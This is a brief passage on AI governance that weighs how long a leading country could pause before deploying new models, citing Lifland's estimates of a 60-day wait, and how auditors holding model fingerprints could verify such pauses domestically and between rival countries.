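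Their disagreement is mostly about long delays. By Lifland's estimates, a country with a six-month lead could adopt a 60-day wait and probably stay ahead, although it would gain only a few months to prepare. For a much longer wait, each country would need to know that its rival was waiting too. An auditor who holds the fingerprint of every new model can check this within one country. For checks between rival countries, each government would have to let outsiders see which models its researchers were using.
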